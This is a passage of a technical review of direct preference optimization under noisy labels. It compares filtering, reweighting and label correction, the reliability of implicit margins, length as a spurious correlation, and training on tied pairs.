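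cDPO and IPO scored worse than plain DPO in every column. PACMR-DPO had the best or equal-best score throughout, but the fixed weight came within 0.04 of it in four of the six columns. If the weight is treated as a constant in each update, a pair's gradient is scaled by σ(m) × σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.10 at both −2 and 2. Pairs with margins near zero therefore have the most influence, and a strongly contradicted label has no more than a well-learned one.

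The network learned to distinguish swapped labels when they were rare enough. On TL;DR with 20% swapped, the average weight was 0.72 for unswapped pairs and 0.33 for swapped ones. On HH-RLHF with 40% swapped, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.52 and 0.50, yet the model still beat DPO. Because the weights are always positive, the method can weaken a wrong label but never reverse it. The consistency test also fails to detect a learned preference for longer responses, since rewording the prompt leaves their lengths unchanged.

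Winsorized DPO (wDPO), which Liu, Yang and colleagues introduced in March 2026 and later renamed *CompassDPO* (2026), limits the influence of extreme pairs. In statistics, winsorizing means replacing an extreme value with a less extreme limit instead of deleting it. The method monitors implicit margins during training. After an initial delay, it mixes a second loss into the DPO loss for a small, capped share of the pairs. It also compresses unusually large losses with a soft limit.

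A hard limit on the loss would come close to deleting high-loss pairs. For example, a pair with a margin of −6 has a DPO loss of 6.0. If the loss were capped at 3, small changes to the model would leave it at 3, so the pair would have no gradient and would not affect that update. A soft limit keeps some of the gradient, and the pair can regain its normal influence if the model later learns it. Liu and colleagues designed the method for safety training and tested it on four base models.

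### The reply from the deletion side

Advocates of deletion object that the corrections with the clearest guarantees depend on an unknown flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests values between 5% and 20% for rDPO, while Liang and colleagues put the noise in practice at 20% to 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation, but the validation labels normally contain errors too.

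Overestimating the flip rate can make the model overconfident. Suppose again that 90% of annotators prefer answer A, but only 10% of labels are swapped, so 82% favour A. An rDPO loss set for a flip rate of 20% would convert this to (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No margin corresponds to a probability above 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the model becomes ever more certain. The same can happen on easy pairs if 20% is the correct average but errors are rarer on those pairs than on hard ones. The cut-off for deleting doubtful pairs can also be wrong, but that doesn't push the remaining margins toward infinity.

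Real errors are also unlikely to be random, but the language-model experiments above that swapped labels all did so at random. Luo and colleagues simulated the harder case of systematic errors in a simple linear model, by tying the swaps to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one, which was about 9 degrees with correct labels. With swapped labels, it was 34 degrees for both DPO and rDPO, 32 for RW-DPO and 33 for deletion. Systematic errors are therefore a problem for correction and reweighting as well as for deletion.

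The same simulations directly compare correction with deletion, which is rare. With random swaps, the overall error was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for a method that discarded suspicious pairs, 0.38 for RW-DPO and 0.16 with correct labels. Deletion achieved almost nine-tenths of RW-DPO's improvement over DPO. When only clear-cut pairs had wrong labels, deletion and RW-DPO detected errors and recovered the preference direction about equally well. Reversing labels should have its largest advantage over deletion in this case, but the simulated data was plentiful enough that losing a few pairs hardly mattered.

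Methods that correct pairs individually do not assume a uniform flip rate, but they rely on the same margins as a filter, so they misjudge the same pairs. Their mistakes can do more harm, because fully reversing a correct label trains the model to prefer the worse response, whereas deleting it only loses one example. A robust loss can also help find mislabeled pairs to delete. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, which limits the influence of outlying pairs and identifies likely mislabels in the process. Removing those pairs from HH-RLHF improved the results of several alignment methods.

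## Whether a low margin marks a wrong label

Deleting, reversing and down-weighting pairs all depend on the assumption that a low or negative margin indicates a wrong label. But the scoring model usually learned from the same labels, so it might repeat the wrong ones instead of contradicting them. The usual reason to expect otherwise comes from research on classification, which found that neural networks learn the regular patterns in their data first and memorise the exceptions later. If preference training works the same way, there is a period when the model has learned the patterns but not yet memorised the errors.

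### Patterns before errors

Ko and colleagues cite four classification papers for this idea. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) showed that image classifiers can fit even random labels almost perfectly, so a network learning a label is not evidence that the label is right. *Early-learning regularization prevents memorization of noisy labels* (2020) described how networks trained on partly wrong labels first predict the true class of many mislabelled images and only later switch to the wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, cited in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), proved that stopping training early protects certain large networks from label noise.

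The other two papers, *Learning from failure* (2020) and *Just Train Twice* (2021), use the same early signal for the opposite purpose. They give more weight to examples that a partly trained network gets wrong, because these are often correctly labelled examples that don't fit a shortcut the network has learned. When the network's early prediction differs from the label, the label may therefore be wrong, or the example may be a valuable exception.

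A rough calculation shows why DPO might learn in this order too. Suppose 80% of labels are right and the model favours the truly better response in every pair by a scaled margin of *m*. Correct labels push this margin up with weight σ(−*m*), and wrong labels push it down with weight σ(*m*). At a margin of 1, the total upward push is 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22 and the downward push is 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.15, so the margin keeps growing. At 1.39, both equal 0.16. The shared pattern then can't lower the loss any further, and the model can lower it only by learning details that set individual pairs apart, which means memorising their labels.

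Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers and found that they memorised the wrong answers before they fitted the right ones. The gap was wider when errors were rarer, and a small image classifier behaved similarly. The paper's explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger training signal than a right one. These experiments used the whole dataset for every update, so the result may not carry over to preference training, which uses small batches. In DPO, all pairs start with the same weight, so wrong labels have no initial advantage, but their weights grow as soon as the model begins to learn the pattern in the correct labels.

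Deng and colleagues trained a Llama model separately on groups of pairs with different margins. Its loss fell about as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive ones, and more slowly on pairs with margins near zero. This result is compatible with the idea that errors take longer to learn, because each group was used alone. Without correct pairs in the training data, reversed labels form a consistent pattern, and preferring the worse response is about as easy to learn as preferring the better one. Wrong labels should be slow to learn only when they are in the minority.

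### When to compute the margins

A scoring model's margins contain little information if it has trained too little, and it may have memorised the wrong labels if it has trained too much. Ko and colleagues compute their first margins with a model that has trained on every label once. Deng and colleagues train their helper model on only 2% to 3% of each dataset, so it scores nearly all the pairs without having trained on their labels.

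Selective DPO, the method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, splits the data in half, trains a model on each half and uses each model to score the other half. It does this for three random splits, which takes six models and gives every pair three scores. A model therefore cannot have memorised the labels of the pairs it scores, although it can still have learned a mistake that many labels share.

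In one experiment, Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels and lengthened the initial phase of ordinary DPO, before their method began correcting labels, from 7% to 30% of training. The extra training did not make the swapped labels harder to detect. The detection AUROC was 0.731 with the short phase and 0.734 with the long one. This is the chance that a randomly chosen swapped pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unswapped one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average score on three benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 73.6 with the longer phase.

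DPO also learns pairs in a stable order. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, with each model's runs using different random subsets of the training data. It recorded the step after which each pair's margin stayed above 0.4. The order was similar across runs, so the pairs that models learn last must have something in common. They could have wrong labels, but they could also have responses of similar quality or depend on a distinction that is hard to learn.

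### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose 2,000 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs are mislabelled. A scoring model identifies the better response 75% of the time, whether or not the pair is labelled correctly, and a filter drops every pair with a negative margin.

- **Correctly labelled pairs:** the model agrees with 6,000 labels and contradicts 2,000.
- **Mislabelled pairs:** the model identifies the better response in 1,500 pairs and therefore contradicts their labels. In the other 500, it makes the same mistake as the label.

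The filter drops 3,500 pairs, of which 1,500 are mislabelled but 2,000 are correct. The remaining 6,500 include 500 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 7.7%.

A scoring model with any accuracy above 50% would lower the error rate among the pairs that are kept. But most of the dropped pairs would be mislabelled only if the model were right more often than the labels, which here means more than 80% of the time. A filter can therefore clean a dataset well even when most of the pairs it removes are correctly labelled.

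An accuracy of 75% is realistic. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with DPO. The model's implicit margins agreed with 71% of the labels on test pairs, or 63% when it had trained on only 5,000 pairs. If 15% of the test labels were wrong at random, the true accuracies would be about 80% and 68%.

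The example optimistically assumes that the model's judgment does not depend on the label. Suppose instead that the model has memorised some of the labels and repeats them, but judges the other pairs as before.

| Share of labels memorised | Mislabelled pairs dropped | Correct pairs dropped | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 1,600 | 11.1% |
| 40% | 900 | 1,200 | 13.9% |
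| 60% | 600 | 800 | 16.3% |
| 80% | 300 | 400 | 18.3% |

In every row, 43% of the dropped pairs are mislabelled, so inspecting a sample of them would not reveal that the filter is catching fewer errors. The outcome is worse if the model memorises wrong labels faster than correct ones, which is possible because DPO gives more weight to labels the model contradicts. If the model had memorised 60% of the wrong labels and none of the correct ones, the filter would drop 600 errors along with 2,000 correct pairs, and the error rate would still be 18.9%.

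### SeRA with swapped labels

To test whether their method still works when some labels are wrong, Ko and colleagues randomly swapped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained TinyLlama on the result. The table shows win rates against the starting model, with Claude 3 as the judge and ties counted as half a win. The tests include AlpacaEval, UltraFeedback's own test prompts, the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark and the 218 of Evol-Instruct.

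| Method | AlpacaEval 20% | Vicuna 20% | Evol-Instruct 20% | UltraFeedback 20% | AlpacaEval 40% | Vicuna 40% | Evol-Instruct 40% | UltraFeedback 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 59.4 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.0 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 47.8 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| cDPO | 47.8 | 51.9 | 47.9 | 53.5 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| rDPO | 69.4 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 68.1 | 53.0 | 61.0 |
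| IPO | 67.6 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 69.0 | 57.9 | 78.8 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| SeRA | 71.2 | 81.3 | 66.1 | 71.1 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 62.6 | 68.3 |

SeRA had the highest win rate in six of the eight columns. IPO led in the other two, by 2 points on Evol-Instruct with 20% of labels swapped and by 5 points on Vicuna with 40% swapped. Neither lead is conclusive, since 5 points on Vicuna is only four questions. When Claude graded the answers from 1 to 10 instead of comparing them, SeRA scored slightly higher than IPO in both cases. At 20%, rDPO was within 2 points of SeRA on AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, but it fell far behind at 40%. cDPO did worse than plain DPO in every column.

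In Ko and colleagues' tables, SeRA's average lead over iterative DPO across the four tests grew from 9.2 points with the original labels to 11.6 with 20% swapped and 13.7 with 40% swapped. Its lead over plain DPO shrank slightly, from 19.3 to 18.7 and then 17.4 points. These results only partly support the paper's claim that SeRA's advantage over both methods was much larger with swapped labels, which Ko and colleagues take as evidence that selection filters out swapped pairs.

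The results with and without swaps may not be fully comparable. IPO's average win rate was 58.3% with the original labels but 71.2% after the researchers swapped a fifth of them. Swapping labels at random should not improve a method by 13 points, so either some setting changed between the experiments or results vary a lot from run to run.

SeRA also had an advantage unrelated to its filter. After the first iteration, 30% of its training set consisted of pairs the model had generated itself, and none of these had deliberately swapped labels. Even if SeRA had chosen the original pairs at random, the share of swapped pairs in its training set would have fallen from 20% to 14%, or from 40% to 28%. The comparison has no run with selection alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing wrong labels.

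### How many of the removed pairs are mislabelled

Ko and colleagues compare the models' win rates, not how many swapped pairs the filter caught. This is typical of research on filters. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, also judges each method by the model trained on the cleaned data, because there is no ground truth for which preferences are correct. The paper suggests that a dataset with partly verified labels would allow a direct test.

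The closest direct measurements come from methods that correct or reweight labels. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Luo and colleagues, the flagged pairs included more right labels than wrong ones, and deleting them would have lowered the share of swapped labels only from 20% to about 16.6%. This is close to the example's row for a model that has memorised 60% of the labels. However, memorisation may not be the cause, because the method flags only strong contradictions and ignores mildly negative margins.

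Cho and colleagues' score of 0.731 is also well above guessing but far from reliable. On average, their method gave swapped pairs a 47% probability of being flipped, compared with 20% for other pairs. A cut-off at 50% would probably miss many of the swapped pairs.

Detection works much better when errors are obvious. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues swapped 5% or 10% of the labels, but only for pairs in which one response was clearly better. As they raised the required difference between the two responses, their method's detection rate rose from 70% to 98%, and the share of flagged pairs that had been swapped rose from 83% to 94%. Cho and colleagues' method caught nearly all the errors in the same simulations, but only 30% to 37% of its flags were correct. Luo and colleagues tuned their own method on validation data without errors, which is rarely available in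 practice.

For real labels, the best evidence comes from comparing them with a second judge's. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the HH-RLHF labels in Wang and colleagues' lowest-margin group. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an earlier report on the same method, treats most labels in the lowest 10% of pairs as incorrect. These margins were averaged over ten reward models, so they should be more reliable than a single model's implicit margins.

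*RLTHF* (2025), which proposes asking people to label only the pairs where human judgment is most useful, reversed every label that its own model contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Models trained by DPO on the altered data won 55.7% and 60.2% of comparisons with their starting model, more than models trained on the original labels. The paper concludes that reversal corrected more labels than it made wrong, which would mean over half of the contradicted labels were wrong. But a higher win rate is only indirect evidence for this, because reversal also makes the labels more consistent with one model's preferences, and consistent labels may be easier to learn from whether or not they are right.

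### Training on the pairs that a filter would reject

Training only on low-margin pairs is another way to find out what they contain. Deng and colleagues removed extreme outliers, then selected 2,000 pairs with the most positive margins, 2,000 with margins near zero and 2,000 with the most negative margins. They did this for both implicit and explicit margins on three datasets, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each selection. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4.

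| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |

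Training on pairs with margins near zero gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, while training on the most negative pairs gave results 15 to 57 points worse. If negative margins only marked close calls, the two groups should have given similar results. The difference suggests that many of the most negative pairs trained the model to prefer worse responses. Those pairs were only the lowest 2% to 3% of each dataset, though, so the result is weak evidence about mildly negative margins. Qi and colleagues found that the lowest 10% of pairs were useful, but they used a different scoring model and a much larger group, so the two results are compatible.

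High margins were less dependable. On TL;DR, the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.75%, compared with 46.50% for random pairs. The helper model had apparently learned something from its 2,000 training pairs that did not match GPT-4's judgments of summary quality. The pairs with the highest explicit margins gave good results on TL;DR but were slightly worse than random pairs on HH-RLHF. High margins from either source can therefore be misleading, and it is hard to predict on which dataset.

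Zhang and colleagues trained models on the 36% of pairs that their combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, had dropped. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting model in 61.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, 17 points less than after DPO on all pairs. Qwen3-8B beat its starting model in 58.3%, 5 to 6 points less than with all pairs. The dropped pairs were less useful, although part of the gap may come from their smaller number.

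Even so, training on the dropped pairs usually improved the models. Across two models, two training methods and three sets of prompts, the win rate was above 50% in 11 of 12 cases, all except Qwen with DPO on the Vicuna benchmark, where it was 46.9%. If most of the dropped labels had been wrong, this training should have made the models worse than before. The result fits the example above, in which 57% of the discarded pairs were correctly labelled. But it doesn't isolate the effect of low margins, because LossDiff-IRM also drops pairs with very high margins.

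### Wrong or too difficult

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Mistral-7B was trained on pairs in order from easy to difficult, and its performance declined when it reached the most difficult ones. Swapping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did little to prevent the decline, which suggests that those labels were mostly right.

However, this experiment used Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset known for its high quality, where errors should be rare. The decline was steeper on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, so wrong labels may have contributed more there.

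A second experiment, on UltraFeedback, reversed only the labels that conflicted with the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. Training on the easiest half of the pairs raised it to 27.1% and 24.9%, respectively. Correcting the labels therefore helped much less than removing difficult pairs. ArmoRM may have missed many errors, but its mistakes would have to be very common to explain such a large difference.

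The researchers also ruled out two other explanations. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch, so that no batch held only difficult ones, helped. They concluded that the difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity, and tested this on the Argilla data with three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Training worked best on the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and on the easiest 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

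The small model did better without 36% of the pairs, but nearly half of those were useful to the large model and were therefore probably labelled correctly. The rest, 19% of all pairs, could be mislabelled, too difficult even for the large model, or both. These percentages are approximate because they are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results, and they depend on ArmoRM's judgments.

### Margin size and rated quality

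Anyone who ranks pairs by margin also assumes that a larger margin means a larger difference in quality. Chittepu and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, where language models rated each response. For a model trained with ordinary DPO, the correlation between the implicit margin and the difference in ratings was only 0.29, so the ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in margins. When the model was trained on 5,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.12.

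The ratings come from language models instead of people, and they are imprecise, which lowers the correlation. But better information about preference strength did not help much. Adding the exact rating differences to the training loss raised the correlation only to 0.34. The paper's own method, which learns from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, raised it to 0.36.

The sign of a margin can be more reliable than its size. Another version of their method identified the preferred response in 80% of test pairs, the highest accuracy in the comparison, yet its margins correlated at only 0.24 with the differences in ratings. A filter that drops only pairs with negative margins uses just the sign, but one that keeps the top 10% or 70% of pairs also depends on the size. When the correlation is weak, many pairs near that filter's cut-off are kept or dropped more or less by chance.

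### Random swaps and real errors

Random label swaps affect easy and difficult pairs equally, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on difficult pairs. *RLTHF* notes that in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, the wrong labels are mixed in with the pairs that are hard to annotate. A scoring model is also least accurate on these hard pairs.

Suppose half the pairs in the 10,000-pair example are easy, with 5% of labels wrong and a scoring model that is right 95% of the time. In the other, difficult half, 35% of labels are wrong and the model is right 55% of the time. The overall error rate is still 20% and the model's overall accuracy is still 75%, but the filter now drops 1,200 mislabelled pairs and 1,700 correct ones. This leaves an error rate of 11.3% instead of 7.7%. Nearly all the remaining errors are in the difficult half, where the error rate falls only from 35% to 31%.

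Errors that follow a pattern are even harder to remove. Suppose half of the 2,000 wrong labels come from a bias that the annotators share, such as preferring confident answers, and the scoring model has learned the same bias, so it agrees with all 1,000 of those labels. If it scores the other pairs as before, the filter drops 750 mislabelled pairs and 2,000 correct ones, and the error rate only falls to 17.2%. Scoring pairs with a model that wasn't trained on their labels doesn't solve this problem, because the labels it was trained on contain the same bias.

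Random swaps also make errors harder to identify, because researchers add them to labels that already contain mistakes. If 15% of labels are wrong to begin with, swapping a random 20% leaves 29% wrong and corrects 3% of all labels by accident. On 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs held out of training, Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. Their method's flip probabilities predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779, slightly better than they predicted the artificial swaps. Some apparent false alarms in experiments with swapped labels may therefore be labels that were wrong before any swapping, or pairs on which both models are wrong.

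## Whether selection removes spurious correlations or strengthens them

Even correctly labelled data can teach a model to reward length, if the better response is usually the longer one. Ko and colleagues present SeRA largely as a remedy for this problem, because they expect a model to learn the real preference before incidental features. But length is easy to detect, and a model may learn it before it learns much about quality. Selecting pairs by that model's margins would then favour pairs whose preferred response is longer, which would strengthen the correlation between length and preference.

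### SeRA's length correlations

Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama on UltraFeedback, either without selecting pairs or after selecting them by GPT-4 score, the reference model's log-probability or implicit reward margin. For each trained model, they compared its rewards for preferred responses with two things, GPT-4's scores for those responses and the responses' length. R² is the share of the variation in rewards that a straight-line fit to either one accounts for.

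| Selection | R² with GPT-4 score | Slope | R² with length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 score | 0.07 | 1.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| Implicit margin | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Margin selection gave the weakest link to response length, but the link to GPT-4's scores was just as weak as without selection. The improvement on length was also small, with R² falling from 0.13 to 0.08, equivalent to a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.28. Log-probability selection gave a large R² for length with a negative slope, so that model had learned to reward short responses.

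Judging by the slopes, the effect of length probably didn't shrink in absolute terms. With margin selection, the reward rose 2.2 times as fast with GPT-4's score as it did without selection, yet R² for that fit stayed at 0.08. If both fits use the same responses, the rewards were about 2.2 times as spread out, and the R² values for length imply that each extra unit of length added roughly 1.7 times as much reward as before. Rounding to 0.01 would hide that change. Relative to the effect of GPT-4's score, the effect of length fell by about a fifth, a smaller improvement than the drop in length's R² from 0.13 to 0.08 suggests.

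Ko and colleagues also varied the retention rate:

| Retention rate | R² with GPT-4 score | R² with length |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The link to length grows steadily as more low-margin pairs enter the data, while the link to GPT-4's score hardly changes. Ko and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit features before spurious ones. However, a model trained on fewer pairs also takes fewer training steps, and they attribute the lower values at 60% to underfitting. Underfitting could also account for part of the trend at higher rates. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would show how much, but the paper does not do this. The wide spread of rewards after margin selection is evidence that this model had not simply trained less, since rewards start at zero and grow as a model moves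 away from its reference.

All these figures come from one 1.1-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one feature, without repeated runs. They describe rewards for existing responses, not the length of the answers the model writes. Length is also not always spurious, because a longer answer may be better. A cleaner test would compare rewards for responses of equal quality and different length.

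One row of the table supports the opposing view, since selection by GPT-4 score raised the R² with length from 0.13 to 0.16. Ko and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 favours long answers. A scorer with a length bias can therefore pass it on through the pairs it selects. Whether implicit margins do the same depends on how much the scoring model relies on length when it computes them.

### How a filter can strengthen a shortcut

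Suppose a scoring model gives quality and length equal weight, so a pair's margin is the preferred response's lead in quality plus its lead in length. If a pair is correctly labelled and its preferred response is better by 1 but shorter by 1.5, the margin is −0.5, and a filter that requires positive margins drops it. If a pair is mislabelled and its preferred response is worse by 0.5 but longer by 2, the margin is 1.5, and the filter keeps it. The table shows an invented dataset of 100 pairs that includes both kinds.

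| Pairs | Label | Quality lead | Length lead | Margin | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | right | +1 | +1.5 | 2.5 | keep |
| 25 | right | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | drop |
| 12 | wrong | −0.5 | +2 | 1.5 | keep |
| 8 | wrong | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | drop |

Filtering reduces the share of wrong labels slightly, from 20% to 18%, but raises the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer from 67% to 100%. A model can therefore fit every remaining label by favouring length. Of the 33 pairs the filter dropped, 25 were correctly labelled examples in which the shorter response was preferred. These could have taught the model not to rely on length.

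The outcome would be different if the scoring model relied less on length. With a weight on length below 0.25, the same filter would drop all 20 wrong labels and keep all 80 right ones. Between 0.25 and 0.67, it would keep every right label but also keep the 12 wrong ones with long preferred responses. Above 0.67, it would start to drop correct pairs with short preferred responses. SeRA's account and the opposing one can therefore both be right, each for scoring models that rely on the spurious feature to a different degree.

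### The opposite rule in image and text classification

SeRA's assumption that networks learn spurious features late conflicts with *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice*, although Ko and colleagues cite both to support it. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that simple or briefly trained models fit the examples that follow an easy spurious correlation and fail on those that break it. In one of its datasets, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well by using the background, but it then mainly misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

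Their method trains a classifier for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second classifier on data that repeats each of those examples several times. Across two image and two text datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses group labels for every training example.

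*Learning from Failure*, as Liu and colleagues describe it, trains two classifiers together. A modified loss makes the first concentrate on easy examples, so it relies on the shortcut even more than an ordinary classifier would. The second weights each example by the first classifier's loss divided by the sum of both losses, so examples that the shortcut explains have little effect on its training. If the second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.77 when the first gives that label a probability of 0.1, and 0.07 when the first gives it 0.95.

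A margin filter does the opposite and drops these examples, because a pair that the scoring model gets wrong has a negative margin. If the 33 low-margin pairs in the invented dataset were counted twice instead of dropped, the preferred response would be the longer one in 50% of pairs, so length would no longer predict the label. The share of wrong labels would rise only from 20% to 21%.

That harm is small only if most of the low-margin pairs are labelled correctly. If most were mislabelled, giving them extra weight would mainly teach the model the errors. Liu and colleagues also found that they needed a small validation set with each example's group marked to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. Marking groups is easy when the spurious feature is the background of a photograph, but in preference data it requires knowing the spurious feature and which response is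 truly better.

### Why more data does not remove the shortcut

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that more data often won't stop a model from relying on length, although it should help if the training set just happens to contain too few counterexamples. They analyse DPO in a simplified setting where a response's reward is a weighted sum of causal features, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which don't.

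Let Δφ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and let μ be the average of Δφ over all pairs. At the start of training every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight and the model's weights move in proportion to μ. If preferred responses are longer on average, the model begins to reward length at the first step. As long as margins stay small, the weights θ̃ (measured relative to the reference model) settle where

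$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}\big]$$

The matrix Σ records how the feature differences vary together. Two properties of the data can give a spurious feature, such as length, weight in this solution. One is an average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected responses, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. The other is a correlation with causal features, which can shift some of the weight for quality onto length even if preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average.

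μ and Σ are properties of the distribution that the pairs come from, so a larger sample estimates them more precisely but doesn't change them. Moya and colleagues accordingly split the loss in performance after deployment into a part due to the limited sample, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, and a part due to a changed correlation, which stays the same however many pairs there are. The spurious weight does harm only when the correlation changes, for example when users ask questions whose best answer is short.

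Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, but it is zero if labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly and depend only on causal features that the model can read perfectly, because the contributions from mean bias and leakage then cancel. The shortcut persists when the spurious feature helps predict labels beyond what the model can tell from the causal features. This is probably the usual case, because length is easier to read from a text than quality.

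When Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlation at test time, a small neural network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* (2026), an article that accompanies their paper, reports that this figure stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues do not study filters, but their formulas can be applied to the invented dataset of 100 pairs. The average lead is 0.70 in quality and 0.53 in length, so after the first step the weight on length is 0.76 of the weight on quality. A model trained to the end on all 100 pairs would give length only about a tenth of the weight of quality, because quality explains the labels better. The timing of the scoring therefore decides what the filter does:

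| Pairs used for the final training | Final weight on length relative to quality |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.10 |
| Positive margins under the fully trained scorer | 0 |
| Positive margins under the scorer after one step | 3.0 |
| All, with the early scorer's negative-margin pairs counted twice | −0.03 |

Scoring early is supposed to protect a filter from memorised errors, but here the early model is the one that relies on the shortcut. The numbers are only illustrative, because the example assumes that the model can read quality directly as a feature, and because the first step also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. Still, they show that a filter can remove a shortcut or greatly strengthen it on the same data, depending only on when it computes the margins.

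### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the preferred one chosen at random. The DPO loss stays the same. Since either response is equally likely to carry the label, the expected loss on a tie with scaled margin *m* is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 1.13 at 2 or −2, and 2.02 at 4 or −4, so it is lowest when the model rewards both responses equally. Because the responses have the same causal features, the model can reach that point only by giving less weight to the features in which they differ. Training on the tie does not reduce the model's weight on quality, because that weight does not affect the margin.

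In the simplified model, the reduction follows a formula. If a share α of the training data consists of ordinary pairs, whose spurious features vary by λ₀, and the spurious features of the ties vary by σ², then the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their former size. With 25% ties that vary as much as ordinary pairs, the limit is 75%. With ties that vary five times as much, it is 37.5%. The neural network behaved similarly. With 25% ties, its accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70% once the training set was large enough.

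Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not matter but correlated almost perfectly with the better hotel in the training data. The table gives the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly. The two hotels in an "informative" tie differ strongly in the spurious features, while those in the other ties differ little.

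| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties greatly improved accuracy when the correlation changed and did not reduce it when the correlation stayed the same. Oddly, the model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. If the model had stopped relying on the spurious features, the two results should be about equal. It may have learned a slight preference for the opposite features, which would raise accuracy only in the reversed test.

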